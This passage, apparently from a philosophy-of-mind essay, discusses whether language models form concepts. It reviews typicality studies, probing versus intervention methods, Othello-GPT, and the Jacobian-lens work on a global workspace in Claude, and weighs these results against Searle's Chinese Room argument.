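People consider some members of a class more typical than others. To most people, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 classes from psychology experiments of the 1970s.

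The researchers first used a standard program to divide each model's vectors for the items into as many groups as people had used. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the groups agreed with people's classes at about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. In one model whose training they could follow, the agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, so it came from training.

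Shani and colleagues then measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its class, such as "robin" to "bird". If the models represented typicality as people do, the items people rated most typical would have been the closest. The correlation between closeness and people's ratings was below 0.15 for most models of the kind behind chatbots, and 0.38 for BERT.

They conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people but lose some of its meaning. Their measure of efficiency, on which lower is better, is

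L = [log₂ n − (1/n) Σ |c| log₂ |c|] + D,

where n is the number of items, |c| is the size of each group, and D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average of its group. The first part is how many bits of information the group gives about which item it is.

Suppose a model's vectors are single numbers, with robin at 1, bat at 2, whale at 8 and penguin at 9. A program that groups nearby numbers will put the robin with the bat and the whale with the penguin. The first part of L is 1 bit and D is 0.25, so L is 1.25. People put the robin with the penguin because both are birds, and the bat with the whale because both are mammals. The first part is still 1 bit, but D is 12.5, so L is 13.5.

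The human classes look inefficient here mainly because the test uses the model's own vectors, and the program, unlike people, chose its groups to keep the vectors in each group close together. If Shani and colleagues measured human classes in this way, as their formula suggests, much of the models' advantage was built into the comparison. They also found no correlation between L and models' scores on a broad test of knowledge, which makes it doubtful that L measures anything a model needs for understanding.

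The result about typicality doesn't depend on L, but it assumes that distances between vectors show how a model treats its classes. Du and colleagues checked a similar assumption on a smaller scale. In the open model Qwen2-VL, the similarities implied by its answers correlated only 0.38 with the distances between its inner representations of the pictures, and the answers were much closer to people's judgments. A model could therefore place "penguin" as near to "bird" as "robin" and still answer that the robin is the more typical bird. Shani and colleagues could not use the method on closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needs access to a model's vectors.

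Even if a model and people really differ in which birds they treat as typical, the model's "bird" could still be about birds. Someone raised at an Antarctic research station might find penguins the most typical birds and still mean the same animals as everyone else. A match wouldn't refute Searle's argument either, since a rule book can also rank robins as more typical than penguins.

### Reading an inner state and changing it

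A group that researchers find in a model's vectors may have no effect on what the model does. Suppose two units in a network both fire whenever the input mentions a cat, but only the first has any connection to the output. A "probe", a small separate program trained to predict from a unit's activity whether the input mentions a cat, will work equally well on either unit. But only switching off the first unit changes the network's answers about cats.

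The probe gives correlational evidence that information about cats is present. An intervention, such as switching off a unit, can show that the network uses the information. The change has to be fairly specific, because damaging a network at random will also spoil its answers about cats. Ideally, the researcher replaces "cat" with "dog" inside the network and gets the answers that would be right for a dog. An artificial change may still work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

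The network that learned to predict Othello moves became a well-known early example because it passed both kinds of test. When Kenneth Li and colleagues altered its internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match the new position, even when no legal game could reach that position. The network therefore can't simply have been looking up games it had memorised.

Li's group looked for black and white pieces and needed fairly complicated probes to find them. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes were enough if they looked for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. The network sorted the board a little differently than people had expected, and a less careful search might have missed this.

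A defender of Searle can accept that the network used a class of squares and treat the intervention as showing only which symbols the program relies on. A man working through Turing's paper machine for chess might also keep coded notes on the position. If somebody altered the notes, he would make a different move, but he still wouldn't know that he was playing chess.

### Words a model is ready to say

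In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied interventions of this kind to large language models. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes its title from a theory of the brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run outside our awareness, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can access. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe and think through a plan to go shopping, but not the processing that keeps her upright.

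A language model works in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, h, which the last layer turns into a score for every possible next token. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words the numbers in a middle layer were tending to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ),

which gives the effect that a tiny change in that layer has on the final numbers. They averaged over a thousand texts and over later positions in each text. If a certain change raised the score of "soccer" by 2 in one text, 0 in another and 4 in a third, its average effect would be 2. Averaging picks out a general readiness to say a word, as opposed to an effect that occurs in only one context. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

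In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the part of the model's inner activity that stood for soccer with the part for rugby and left the rest unchanged, the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, swaps like this put the new word, which had not been in the top ten before, among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

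That much is not very surprising, since they had defined the lens by its effect on words. Their control experiment is more informative. They extracted the model's whole inner pattern for a concept and split it into the part that the lens could describe and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation in the pattern, but exchanging it worked 59% of the time. Exchanging the remainder at the same strength worked 5% of the time. A probe might well have found the concept in either part, so correlation alone could have misled them.

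Some of the contents that the lens picks out never appear in the output. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. They report that when they suppressed the activity that the lens picks out, models could still speak fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

Another experiment fits the difference between having a class and having a concept. It used a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not show up in the lens while the model processed the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, the model answered correctly, and adjective-related words did show up. In the first case, the model sorted words correctly without having the name of the class ready for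 use, rather like the English speakers who hear /r/ and /l/ as different but have no representation of /r/ to think with. However, the lens mostly finds concepts that a single token can express, so it may miss others.

These results are stronger evidence of concepts than similar sorting is, because the states take part in reasoning and speech. They are weaker evidence of reference. The lens identifies a state by the word it tends to produce, so exchanging soccer for rugby shows that the state controls which word comes out. It could do that whether it was about a game or only about a word. If the exchange also made the model say that a team has fifteen players instead of eleven, it would be harder to treat the state as only a label. But that would be another connection inside the system, and the man with the slips and his counterpart with the gardener's slips had the same connections inside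 their rooms.

The result has drawn attention partly because of its link with consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues compare the workspace only with "access consciousness", meaning that information is available for reasoning and speech, and take no position on whether it feels like anything to be the model. They also note that the brain's workspace seems to depend on signals travelling in loops, while the process they describe runs through the model's layers once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and Gurnee and colleagues revised their paper partly in response to questions the two asked while writing it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

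A defender of Searle can accept all the interventions. The man running the model by hand would have the same numbers in his notes, and if somebody changed the ones for soccer, he would hand out the word for rugby without understanding either. But he can't so easily say that a model's reports about its own states only repeat what people have written about theirs. In a further experiment, the researchers told the model that somebody might have planted a thought in it, then added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" to its inner activity. In most trials, the model reported the added word, which did not appear elsewhere in the answer. The wording of such a report surely comes from human writing, but the thought it named depended on the model's actual state. Searle would reply that a gauge can also report the state of an engine, and that nobody has shown that the model is conscious of what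 it reports.
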